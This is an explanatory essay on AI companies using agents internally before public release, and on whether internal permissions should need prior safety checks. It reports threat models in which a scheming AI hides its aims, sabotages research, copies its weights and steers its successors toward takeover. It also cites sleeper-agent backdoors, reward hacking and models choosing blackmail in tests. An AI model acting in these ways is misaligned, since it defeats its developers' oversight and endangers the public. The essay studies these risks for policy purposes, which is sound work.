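# AI agents used inside AI companies, and whether internal use should need clearance

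## What internal use is, and how safety checks came to sit at public release

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use each new model on their own code, computers and research, often weeks or months before anyone outside can try it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. "Internal use" means the same thing. Public release, or external deployment, means making the model available to customers or the public.

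Agents do a growing share of the internal work. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little human input. Inside an AI company, an agent can have access to the systems that produce and supervise AI models, including its own successors.

Most of the safety checks that companies set up in 2023 and 2024 came just before public release. These checks served as a gate, a decision point that a model must pass before a given use may begin. Should a new model also have to pass a gate before it receives permissions inside the company that built it? And how far is it true that companies have no such gate, given that their practices differ and have changed from year to year?

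### One model's path from training to release

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a useful example because OpenAI published several dates from its development. OpenAI trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, OpenAI used human ratings of the model's answers to make it more useful and to teach it to refuse some requests. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the model's capabilities seem to come mainly from the first stage, and that the second does not improve its exam results. A company therefore has a model with most of its eventual abilities while the safety work is still under way.

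The company saves snapshots, also called checkpoints, which are copies of the model from a point during or after training. A snapshot runs like any other model, so staff can test it or work with it while later versions are still in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. They tested early versions first, then versions with some safeguards. OpenAI also built automatic tests for content such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and used them to compare snapshots of the model during training. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably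 could not yet. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

At some point before GPT-4's release, OpenAI staff started using it in their jobs. In two sentences of the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that the model had already had "great impact" on support, sales, content moderation and programming, and that it was helping people evaluate the outputs of AI systems. OpenAI didn't say when this use began and mentioned no check before it. GPT-4 went through plenty of testing, some of it very early, but the testing informed the decision to launch the model rather than the decision to use it internally.

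The length of time GPT-4 was used internally before release is less certain than later writing suggests. Stix and colleagues state that it was available internally for six months before release. But OpenAI said it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, and Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that about six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use followed pre-training. The six-month figure therefore describes work on the model, not internal use. About seven months passed between the end of training and release, and it is unknown for how much of that time the sales team used GPT-4.

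The evidence for other early gaps between internal use and public release is similarly fragmentary. Stix and colleagues list Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024, using the prototype for safety research in between. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook code. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, has firmer dates.

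### What an agent does in a working day

In 2022, GPT-4 mostly produced text that a person then used or threw away, whereas an agent carries out the steps of a task itself. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* describes how developers and non-technical staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hand projects and routine tasks to the company's coding agent.

In an ordinary assignment, an engineer might notice that a training job has slowed down and ask the agent to find out why. The agent searches the code, reads the logs of recent jobs, edits a file, runs the tests, gets an error, edits the file again and submits the change for a colleague to review. A research agent gets a less specific task, such as checking whether a different mix of training data makes a small model better at arithmetic. It writes the experiment, starts it on the company's computers, collects the results hours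 later and proposes the next one.

Each of these steps needs a permission, which is the technical ability to read, change or run something. Telling an agent to leave the training data alone does not remove its permission if its account can still edit the files.

An agent with permission to read can open the training code, for instance to check a colleague's change for bugs. That code contains some of the company's most valuable secrets, and nearby files may show how the company monitors its agents. An agent with permission to write can change the training code, and therefore the next model. An agent with permission to run code can start an experiment on company computers. The experiment uses expensive computing time and may continue long after anyone last checked on it.

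This grouping comes from Stix and colleagues, who admit that it is imprecise. They count merging finished code into the company's shared repository as running code, though a programmer might call it writing code. How the step is classified matters less than the step itself, because a draft does nothing until someone merges it. In 2025 they described review by a human engineer before merging as the best current practice, but warned that agents might soon produce code faster than people could read it.

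An agent that combines permission to read research results, write code, run experiments and merge its own changes can carry out the whole research cycle on its own. The most extreme case Stix and colleagues consider is an agent with all three permissions over its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), its training, or the tools that oversee it. They wrote that this could happen if no limits were set in advance, but they had no public evidence of which permissions companies were granting.

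### Models that comply with every request

The model behind an internal agent may also differ from the public one. Fine-tuning for release usually teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Companies also keep versions without that training, usually called "helpful-only" models, which comply with whatever the user asks. Companies may let staff use these for research, but they don't offer them to the public because anyone who wanted help with an attack would get it.

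Companies have a good reason to make versions of their models without safeguards. A model that refuses a test question about weapons may still be able to answer it, so a test on the public version can understate the model's abilities. Anthropic (2023) made this point in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI planned to test versions that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular misuse. A serious check before public release therefore requires some people inside the company to work with the unguarded model first.

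OpenAI had a model close to such a version of GPT-4, which it calls GPT-4-early. It was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, and it was more willing than the launch version to help with planning attacks or finding websites that sell illegal goods. Staff and outside experts tested it, but customers never got it. Stix and colleagues point out that if a company builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model, the tool's users gain abilities that are blocked in the public version. The company can then learn little about the tool from the launch version's test results.

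### Why the checks stood at release

Most industries test consumer products before release. Car makers run crash tests, toy makers look for parts that a child could choke on, and medical device makers hold clinical trials, all before the first sale, because the person most at risk is the customer. In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which traces pre-release testing in AI to the same way of thinking about products. This approach makes sense if most of the harm comes from malicious users or from mass adoption.

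That description was fair for the chatbots of 2023. Most of the twelve risk areas in the GPT-4 system card, including false answers, disinformation, privacy and overreliance, are problems that arise once many people have the model.

Governments also focused first on checks before public release. At the 2023 Bletchley summit in the UK, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

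### What the first policies required of internal use

Meanwhile, companies began to publish frontier safety policies, an idea METR proposed in 2023. In these policies, they set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The early policies focused mostly on release, but their clauses on internal use differed considerably, and the first policy went further in covering it than the two that followed.

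Anthropic's policy, in force from 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter measures at each level. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months. In its summary table, the deployment measures column is headed "Required for internal/external use". For ASL-3, the first level at which a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic promised to log all internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The policy also mentions the danger of a model escaping during internal use.

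As written, this comes close to requiring clearance for internal use. Anthropic's measures for producing ASL-3 outputs "externally or internally" included thorough testing by experts, which had to find no route to catastrophic misuse. But the policy counted that testing as a kind of internal use, so some internal use had to happen before a model could pass, and it did not distinguish between testing a model and putting it to work. The policy also had no immediate effect on staff, because Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, where the measures were mostly about customers: usage rules, refusal training, and channels for reporting bad outputs.

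OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, defined deployment in a footnote as the ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", which left out internal use. OpenAI would rate each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. A model still rated high after safeguards could not go to customers, but OpenAI could develop it further. Only a critical rating would stop development.

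The effect is odd in the category OpenAI called model autonomy. One sign of a high rating was that the model could carry out open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, such as an OpenAI code change that trains a new model using internal tools. This is the work of an internal research agent, yet the resulting ban applied to use by customers. Some protections did apply inside the company. For a model rated high before safeguards, OpenAI promised tighter security against theft, which might include limiting access to named people and running the model only in restricted environments. For a model rated critical, it wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless told to. None of these measures required a decision before staff began using a model rated high.

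Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 May 2024. The company planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Only the top two of the framework's four levels of deployment safeguards mention internal use. The third level includes "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments", and the top level includes "highly restricted and monitored internal use". Google DeepMind called these measures illustrative and aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. The stated purpose of the monitoring was to prevent inappropriate access to a dangerous capability, which is a concern about employees. Google DeepMind listed misalignment, where the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a topic for future versions.

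Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to write policies of this kind. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, the companies commit to assessing risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. One clause calls for safeguards against insider threats, but its purpose is to protect unreleased weights from theft.

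The text does not mention internal use. A generous reading could include it under "lifecycle", or under the instruction to consider the context in which companies develop and deploy their models. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so each company could decide for itself whether the word covered use by its own staff. Twelve companies had published policies by the time of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), and several had already revised their first versions. METR found that the policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

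## Early 2025: the argument that internal use is a risky deployment

In early 2025, two groups that evaluate AI models argued that a check at public release comes too late. METR made the case in a short post in January, and Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research made it at greater length in April. Neither group set it out formally, but their claims fit together as an argument with five premises:

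1. Companies put their most capable models to work internally before the public gets them, and may never release some of them.
2. Inside the company, these models can run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than customers get, and they do more consequential work, above all AI research.
3. A model in that position can seriously harm people outside the company, even if the company never releases it.
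4. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent that harm.
5. Left to themselves, companies will take less care over internal use than the public would want.

If all five claims hold, internal use is a risky deployment in its own right, and a company should have to check a model before using it internally. In 2025, the evidence for these claims was very uneven.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

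It was publicly known in 2025 that AI companies used models before releasing them. The commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and was still months from release. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears.

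Some of the best-known gaps don't show how long staff had been using the model for their work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, lists two of these in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). One is the seven months for GPT-4, and the other is the roughly ten months between the first reports of "Q*", an OpenAI project, and the release of o1, the reasoning model that came out of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) does give a figure for internal availability, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic at least six weeks before the company announced it.

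The forecast that companies might keep their best models internal for good was based on their incentives. Stix and colleagues reasoned that research talent is an AI company's scarcest and most valuable resource, so a company that can automate it will pull ahead, and further ahead if its rivals can't buy the same system. AI Frontiers cited an early sign of this at Google, which encouraged its engineers to use "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that it had trained on proprietary data and did not offer to outsiders. Kokotajlo added political motives, arguing that the leaders of a project close to human-level AI would fear a public backlash, faster competition and perhaps a government shutdown, much as the managers of the Manhattan Project feared that Congress would cut their funding if it found out about the bomb.

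Companies also have a financial reason to release models quickly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), explains that they recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. Shlegeris thinks competition has already shortened the delays before release, and doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. But he expects this to reverse if one company gets far enough ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes an outcome in between, where companies sell products built with their top models but not access to the models themselves.

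The clearest case since then of a company holding back a model doesn't fit the commercial theory very well. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). The essay treats the delay as a mistaken safety measure rather than an attempt to keep a research advantage.

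Most of the argument doesn't depend on a long delay between internal use and public release. An agent with broad permissions could do damage on its first day of internal use, so a six-week delay is enough for the problem to arise. The length of the delay matters more for the fear that a company could become very powerful without anyone noticing.

### How internal systems differ from public ones

Stix and colleagues described three differences between the systems companies use internally and those they sell. The first is in safeguards. Companies test public models thoroughly and train them to follow published principles. An internal system might start work before any full assessment, and the company would then learn what it can do through "dogfooding", the industry's word for using your own product. It might also have permission to change code, run commands and access critical infrastructure,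 with little supervision.

Stix and colleagues called the second difference privileged access, meaning who gets to use the system. The users could be everyone at the company, a few teams or only some executives. They could also be other AI systems, which worried Stix and colleagues most, because humans could lose control of a loop of systems instructing each other.

Third, the tasks differ. A customer might ask a model for a website or a summary, while the company asks it to write training code or run experiments for the next model. An error in training code can end up in every later model, so it can spread further than an error in a customer's website.

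Only part of this was public in 2025. OpenAI had described a version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards, and Google had said that AI generated more than 25% of its new code. Nobody outside the companies knew which permissions internal agents had, so Stix and colleagues wrote that these systems "may" have weaker constraints and "might" have wider permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is less cautious. It lists the same three differences under slightly different names, but says that internal and external deployment differ "systematically" in these ways.

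If the main danger is a malicious user, internal use should be safer than public release. Internal users are few, and the company hired them, knows who they are and can dismiss them. A public model has millions of users the company does not know, some of them hostile.

Shlegeris answers this in another essay, *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Companies already defend themselves against disloyal engineers and outside hackers. A disloyal engineer is dangerous because engineers need detailed access to sensitive systems. But there are fairly few engineers, and they can't keep testing the company's defences, because a company that catches one doing so can fire them or call the police. Outside hackers are far more numerous and can keep trying, but they start with almost no access. An internal agent has an engineer's access and can run in as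 many copies as there are outside attackers, and the threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter it.

A company could respond by giving agents less access than engineers have. Some developers apparently plan to do this by building small, locked-down systems for their agents to work through. A commenter under the same essay doubted that this could last. If a company wants agents to do engineering and research from start to finish, the work will stop and wait for a person wherever the agents lack an employee's permissions. Restricting permissions is technically possible, but the company loses some of the speed it wanted agents for.

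### Which harms a test at release would miss

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that an AI system can endanger people outside the company before its release. He thought an AI company was more like a laboratory testing a new pathogen, which can escape, than a car maker driving a faulty prototype around its own grounds, which doesn't endanger pedestrians elsewhere. An AI that helps write the security code meant to contain it might leave a flaw that lets it escape.

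METR named three harms of this kind: theft of the model, misuse by staff, and misaligned behaviour.

Theft is the easiest of the three risks to understand, because anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model even if the company never releases it. Stopping an internal project ends the risks of using the model, but METR pointed out that the weights can still be stolen. AI Frontiers lists several security failures that make this plausible. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. In July 2025 a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither is a known theft of a frontier model's weights, but the xAI leak shows that outsiders can gain access to internal models. In *Managing Risks from Internal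 AI Systems* (2025), Acharya and Delaney judged that the industry's security was probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

The risk of theft supports the claim that release is too late for a first check, but it is a weaker reason for a check on internal use, because a thief can take a model that nobody is using. The remedy for theft is better security before the company trains the model.

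METR argued that an employee might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, though it had no actual case of this. It thought that society probably doesn't want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems. Testing a model after staff have started using it can't prevent such misuse. Testing it earlier would help only partly, because a test could show that the model can plan a cyberattack, but not which employee might ask it to. Limiting access and keeping records of use address that risk more directly.

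The third harm METR describes comes from the model itself. A misaligned agent could sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. It could do some of this while the company is still training it.

By the summer of 2025 there was considerable evidence that models sometimes behave in ways their developers don't want. AI Frontiers mentions that OpenAI's o1 exploited software bugs in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, and that Anthropic's Claude had technically completed tasks while defeating their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. When Anthropic tested 16 leading models from various developers, it found deception and even blackmail in all of them when this helped them reach their goals. Anthropic designed those situations to provoke such behaviour. The results made METR's third harm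 more credible, but they did not show that any agent had sabotaged the company that built it.

### A scheming model that helps build its successors

Apollo's report combines these dangers into two longer scenarios. One concerns scheming, which means that a model pursues misaligned aims while hiding them.

The scenario begins when a company uses a highly capable model for AI research. The model is a schemer, but it behaves normally and does useful work, so nobody at the company knows. It helps build a better model, which takes over as the company's automated researcher and helps build the next one. With each round the research speeds up and people can follow less of it. Meanwhile the schemer establishes itself across the company's systems, alters the process that trains new models and makes hidden copies of itself. It gathers power this way until, in Apollo's account, human intervention is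 virtually impossible.

This is worse than an ordinary security breach because the agent could control its successors. A company can shut down one misbehaving agent and repair the damage, but if the agent has influenced how the company trains its next model, shutting it down may not be enough. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes a similar point. In that story, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which shares its misalignment. By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendants kill off humanity in 2030, but the last good moment to intervene came before Agent-4 took over the research.

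The scenario requires a model that can do research with little help, training that has given it hidden aims, company oversight that misses those aims, and changes made by the model that survive in its successors. In August 2025, only the first of these was visibly under way. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, about half the time, and that the length of tasks that models could complete at that rate was doubling roughly every seven months. At that level, GPT-5 was a capable assistant but still far from automating a research department.

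There was some laboratory evidence that oversight can fail. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. But the researchers had deliberately trained in the hidden behaviour, so the experiment gave little evidence of how often ordinary training produces a schemer. The result is also a problem for proposals to test models before internal use, because a good schemer would pass that test too.

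Apollo called both of its scenarios illustrative and wrote in conditional terms throughout. It started from a prediction by experts that AI would match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. The loop of models building better models and the scheming model inside it were both forecasts at the time.

### A company that gathers power unseen

The other scenario could happen even if the models were perfectly obedient. A company uses its models to speed up its research until its internal systems are far ahead of anything on the market. Apollo calls this an "internal intelligence explosion". Outsiders see only the public products, so governments and the rest of society don't realise they need to prepare. The company turns its lead into economic and political power that could eventually rival that of a state. If it also lacks checks on its leadership, a small group, or even one person, could use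 the systems to stage a coup.

Kokotajlo expected a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously. He also thought that people with good intentions might cling to power. For example, a leader who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear being put on trial and ask the AI how to avoid it.

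He had once believed secrecy was safer because openness would set off a race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He expected the Chinese government to find out about an important project anyway, just as Soviet spies had learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress still did not know about it.

In a rough estimate for 2026, Shlegeris guessed that working inside a frontier AI company would tell him about as much, on matters useful for AI safety, as seeing 2.5 months into the future from outside. The median answer among the company staff he asked was similar. He is a well-connected outsider who hears a lot of industry gossip, so legislators and ordinary citizens are presumably further behind. A lead of that size is modest, but Shlegeris warns that it could grow just when it matters most, and that two months would cover far more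 progress if AI were speeding up the research.

Testing models wouldn't prevent this scenario, because a model could pass every test for misalignment and still help its owner seize power. Disclosure to people outside the company would help, as would internal rules that stop any one group from using the systems alone. Apollo therefore recommended sharing information with governments as well as running safety tests before internal use.

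### Whether companies would be careful anyway

A company has reason to be careful with its own agents, because it is the first to suffer if one deletes important files or leaks the training code. AI Frontiers accepts that no company wants its models to be stolen or to cheat at their tasks.

An AI company would bear only part of the harm if things went badly wrong, yet the stricter forms of security are very expensive and slow down its research. RAND, a policy research organisation, has a scale of five security levels for AI companies, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. According to AI Frontiers, this level would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level. Some useful work, such as fixing bugs in open-source software that everyone relies on, benefits competitors equally,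 so each company is tempted to leave it to the others. A company that waits for a serious breach before investing may then need years to build good security.

Customers put pressure on companies to make public products safe. If a public chatbot gives dangerous advice, users complain, journalists write about it and business clients may leave. An internal agent has no customers, so if it cuts corners on an experiment, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it. Legal liability might not help much either. AI Futures Project worries that a law making developers liable for substantial harm would lead them to delay public release without changing internal use, since internal use rarely harms outsiders directly.

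Self-interest will therefore probably lead a company to deal well with frequent, visible failures, because they disrupt its work. Self-interest protects much less reliably against a rare theft by a foreign state, or sabotage that is hard to detect and shows up only in a later model.

### Arguing from thin evidence

Much of the case in early 2025 depended on what companies had not published. Adler, for instance, concluded from public materials that internal use was largely unmonitored, but a company could monitor its agents closely without telling anyone. At least one company had considered the problem, since Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to log and monitor internal use once its models reached ASL-3.

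METR argued that companies were imposing risks on members of the public who had neither been told nor agreed, and that those people had a right to know what precautions existed and to have independent experts examine them. Secrecy can also cause harm itself. METR gave the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures. People who don't know that such a system exists are easier to fool because they don't know to be suspicious of what they see.

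This is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies were careless. The claim that internal use needed no clearance remained partly a guess until companies published more about their practices.

### Where the checks should go instead

METR thought tests before release were probably necessary, because they can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it wanted more emphasis on three other measures that it considered neglected.

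- **Earlier tests.** Companies should forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one they can't handle safely. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.
- **Security and monitoring inside the company.** Companies should secure the weights they have before developing more powerful models, and improve the methods they use to watch for misuse by staff and misbehaviour by agents.
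- **Openness about models the public can't use.** Companies should publish how they decide whether to build larger models and how they handle dangerous capabilities, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers. They could still keep some details secret for security reasons.

The word "widespread" allows a small team to use a model while testing it, which is hard to avoid. But if a model can cause harm during training, even a check before internal use may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took this view in a comment quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), saying he expected a smart misaligned model to do harm "during training or internal evals already".

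In June 2026, AI Futures Project concluded that if internal use is the dangerous stage, delaying only the public release could make matters worse. The company would continue its own research with the new model, while outside researchers, officials and the public would have less time to study it and respond. For models able, or nearly able, to automate AI research, the group thought the best policy would be to reverse the usual order and release them publicly *before* using them for research inside the company.

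The group acknowledged that the proposal has drawbacks. Early release would give access to people who want to misuse a model, and would let rival companies use it to speed up their own work. The group expected delaying release to reduce misuse in the short term, but was less sure about the effect over several years. It also allowed that some models might be too dangerous to use inside or outside the company, and therefore possibly too dangerous even to train.

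## Should precaution apply before internal permissions are granted?

Nobody outside the companies could say in 2025 how likely an internal agent was to cause serious harm. Environmental regulators have long had the same difficulty with new chemicals and pollutants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease. Regulators often disregarded such dangers for lack of scientific proof, which often arrived too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle, a response to this history, roughly means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will occur.

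### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This is the weak form of the principle, which rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open which measure to take. Under a rule like this, an AI company could not refuse to check its agents merely because nobody had proved that agents commit sabotage, but it could still argue that a particular check costs too much.

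The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The UN's World Charter for Nature came close to this in 1982, advising that where people do not fully understand an activity's potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". The *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998, is explicit that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". It also covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small or reversible. For internal use, the strong form would require a company to show that an agent is safe before giving it a permission.

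*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that AI developers should bear this burden. It draws on a 1995 dissent by Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, in a case about nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. This applies even more to internal use than to public release, because outsiders can at least experiment with a public model. But in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. The paper also applies the burden when developers put AI products on the market, which METR considered too late.

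*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions of the principle, including intermediate ones, taken from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Applied to agents, the mildest would merely permit regulation despite uncertainty. A stricter one would add a margin of safety by giving an agent fewer permissions than its test results seem to justify. Another would require the best available safeguards, such as the best known monitoring, unless the company can show that there is no appreciable risk. The strictest would withhold the permission until the company has shown this.

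### The risks of holding back

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago when he wrote the article, thought the weak form sensible and close to a truism. He rejected the strong form because it gives no guidance. Regulation also creates risks, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids the regulation too. Long testing of a new medicine protects patients from an unsafe drug, but other patients may die waiting for a good one. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

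An AI agent without permission to change a company's code can't sabotage it, but it can't repair a security flaw either. A long wait might also let a less careful rival get ahead. If the company had to prove each option safe before choosing it, it could neither use the agent nor hold it back.

Some critics of AI regulation want to delay it until regulators know more. One of them, McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AI's benefits are certain, while experts disagree about its existential risk. Such critics often cite Sunstein but tend to leave out an exception he made. For potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, he accepted a large margin of safety, as long as regulators chose the least costly way to achieve it.

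In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel offers a general answer to the objection that the principle leads to paralysis. He treats it as a template with three blanks: how strong the evidence of harm must be, what kind of harm counts, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means passing tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the completed rule not also count against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency favors the less burdensome of the precautions that meet this requirement. Steel points out that requiring a minimum of evidence would not be enough to prevent paralysis, because the harms of the precaution might meet that minimum too.

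Suppose the completed rule requires a company to test an agent before letting it change training code if there is a scientifically plausible way for the agent to corrupt the company's next model beyond repair. To check the rule for consistency, the company asks whether the testing itself could cause irreparable harm in an equally plausible way. It is hard to think of such a harm from a ten-day delay, but much easier with a two-year delay, since a rival with worse safeguards could overtake the company. The rule can therefore consistently justify the short delay, but may not be able to justify the long one. If human review of every change would protect the training code just as well as keeping the agent away from it, efficiency requires the company to choose the less burdensome option.

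I expect most disagreements would remain after this procedure, because people differ over which harms are plausible, but they would at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

### Training, permissions or release

A company could take precautions before it trains a model, before it gives the model permissions, or before it releases the model to the public.

Before training a model, a company can still prevent every harm the model might do, including harm from theft. But it has no model to test, so it can only forecast from smaller ones, and if it decides not to train the model, it gives up all of the model's benefits based on that forecast. Before public release, the company knows the most about the model, partly because its own staff have been using it, but by then an agent may have spent weeks changing code and running experiments.

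Just before a company grants internal permissions, the model exists and can be tested, but it has not yet worked on anything important. Some tests require permissions too, but these can be limited to copies. For example, an evaluator can give an agent a duplicate of the training code and see what it changes.

One difficulty is that internal use may not begin at a single moment. A few researchers try an early snapshot, then one team starts using it, then someone connects it to more tools. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* criticises a US federal framework for assuming that deployment is a one-time event rather than a gradual transition. A company that clears a model once, on the day staff first use it, would have the same problem. It could instead check each important permission separately. An agent might then be allowed to read code at first and to merge its own changes a month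 later. Separate checks follow the risk more closely, but they require more decisions, and people who make the same decision every week tend to stop thinking about it.

The company would still need security against theft before training, and a check against misuse by customers before release.

### What a company can take back

A company can withdraw a permission in minutes. Whether it can also reverse what the agent did with the permission is another matter.

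An agent's changes to code are easy to undo if someone notices a problem, because programmers keep a history of changes and can restore an earlier version. If the agent's change affected how the company trained its next model, restoring the code isn't enough. The company has to go back to a snapshot from before the tampering and repeat the training, which requires knowing when the tampering began. If the new model has meanwhile been working as an agent, the company has to check that work too. And if an agent sends secrets or model weights to a computer outside the company, the company can't get them back by repairing its own systems.

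Whether a harm is reversible depends a good deal on how soon someone discovers it. A sabotaged line of training code that is trivial to fix on the first day might be practically impossible to fix three models later.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an option is a right to act later, and the buyer pays for it whether or not they use it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the price as a premium for keeping flexibility while new information comes in. When a company delays a permission to test an agent, the premium is the work lost during the delay. If the tests find no problems, the company can then grant the permission.

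Ten lost days of an agent's work can't be recovered either, but the company can estimate roughly what they are worth. It has no comparable estimate for the harm from a stolen model.

This suggests being relaxed about permissions whose worst results the company can reverse, such as editing a draft that a person will review. The strictest checks would apply to an agent's access to its own weights, the training of its successors, and the tools that monitor it. Combinations of permissions also matter, because an agent that can read secrets is much less of a worry if it can't reach the internet.

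### Pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Regulators in other industries already check some dangerous products before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven such industries, including nuclear research reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They focused on US rules for three of them, because accidents there could be severe, widespread, fast and hard to remedy, like the ones they feared from AI.

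The rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins apply earliest. An organisation needs a certificate of registration from the US Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, whether or not it intends to sell anything. It has to submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment.

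The rules for new chemicals become stricter as use expands. A manufacturer that makes small quantities only for research is exempt from the usual notice to the EPA, but it must assess the health risks from the information it has and tell everyone who may come into contact with the substance about them, including its own employees. To try out the chemical with a few potential customers, which the rules call test marketing, it must first convince the EPA that this will not pose an unreasonable risk. Its application states the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive or be exposed to the chemical, and how long the trial will last.

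Pesticide makers need an experimental use permit from the EPA before they test an unregistered product in the field. They submit results from earlier tests, such as tests of how toxic the pesticide is to its targets and to other plants and animals. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are insufficient, and it sets the conditions of the trial in any permit it grants.

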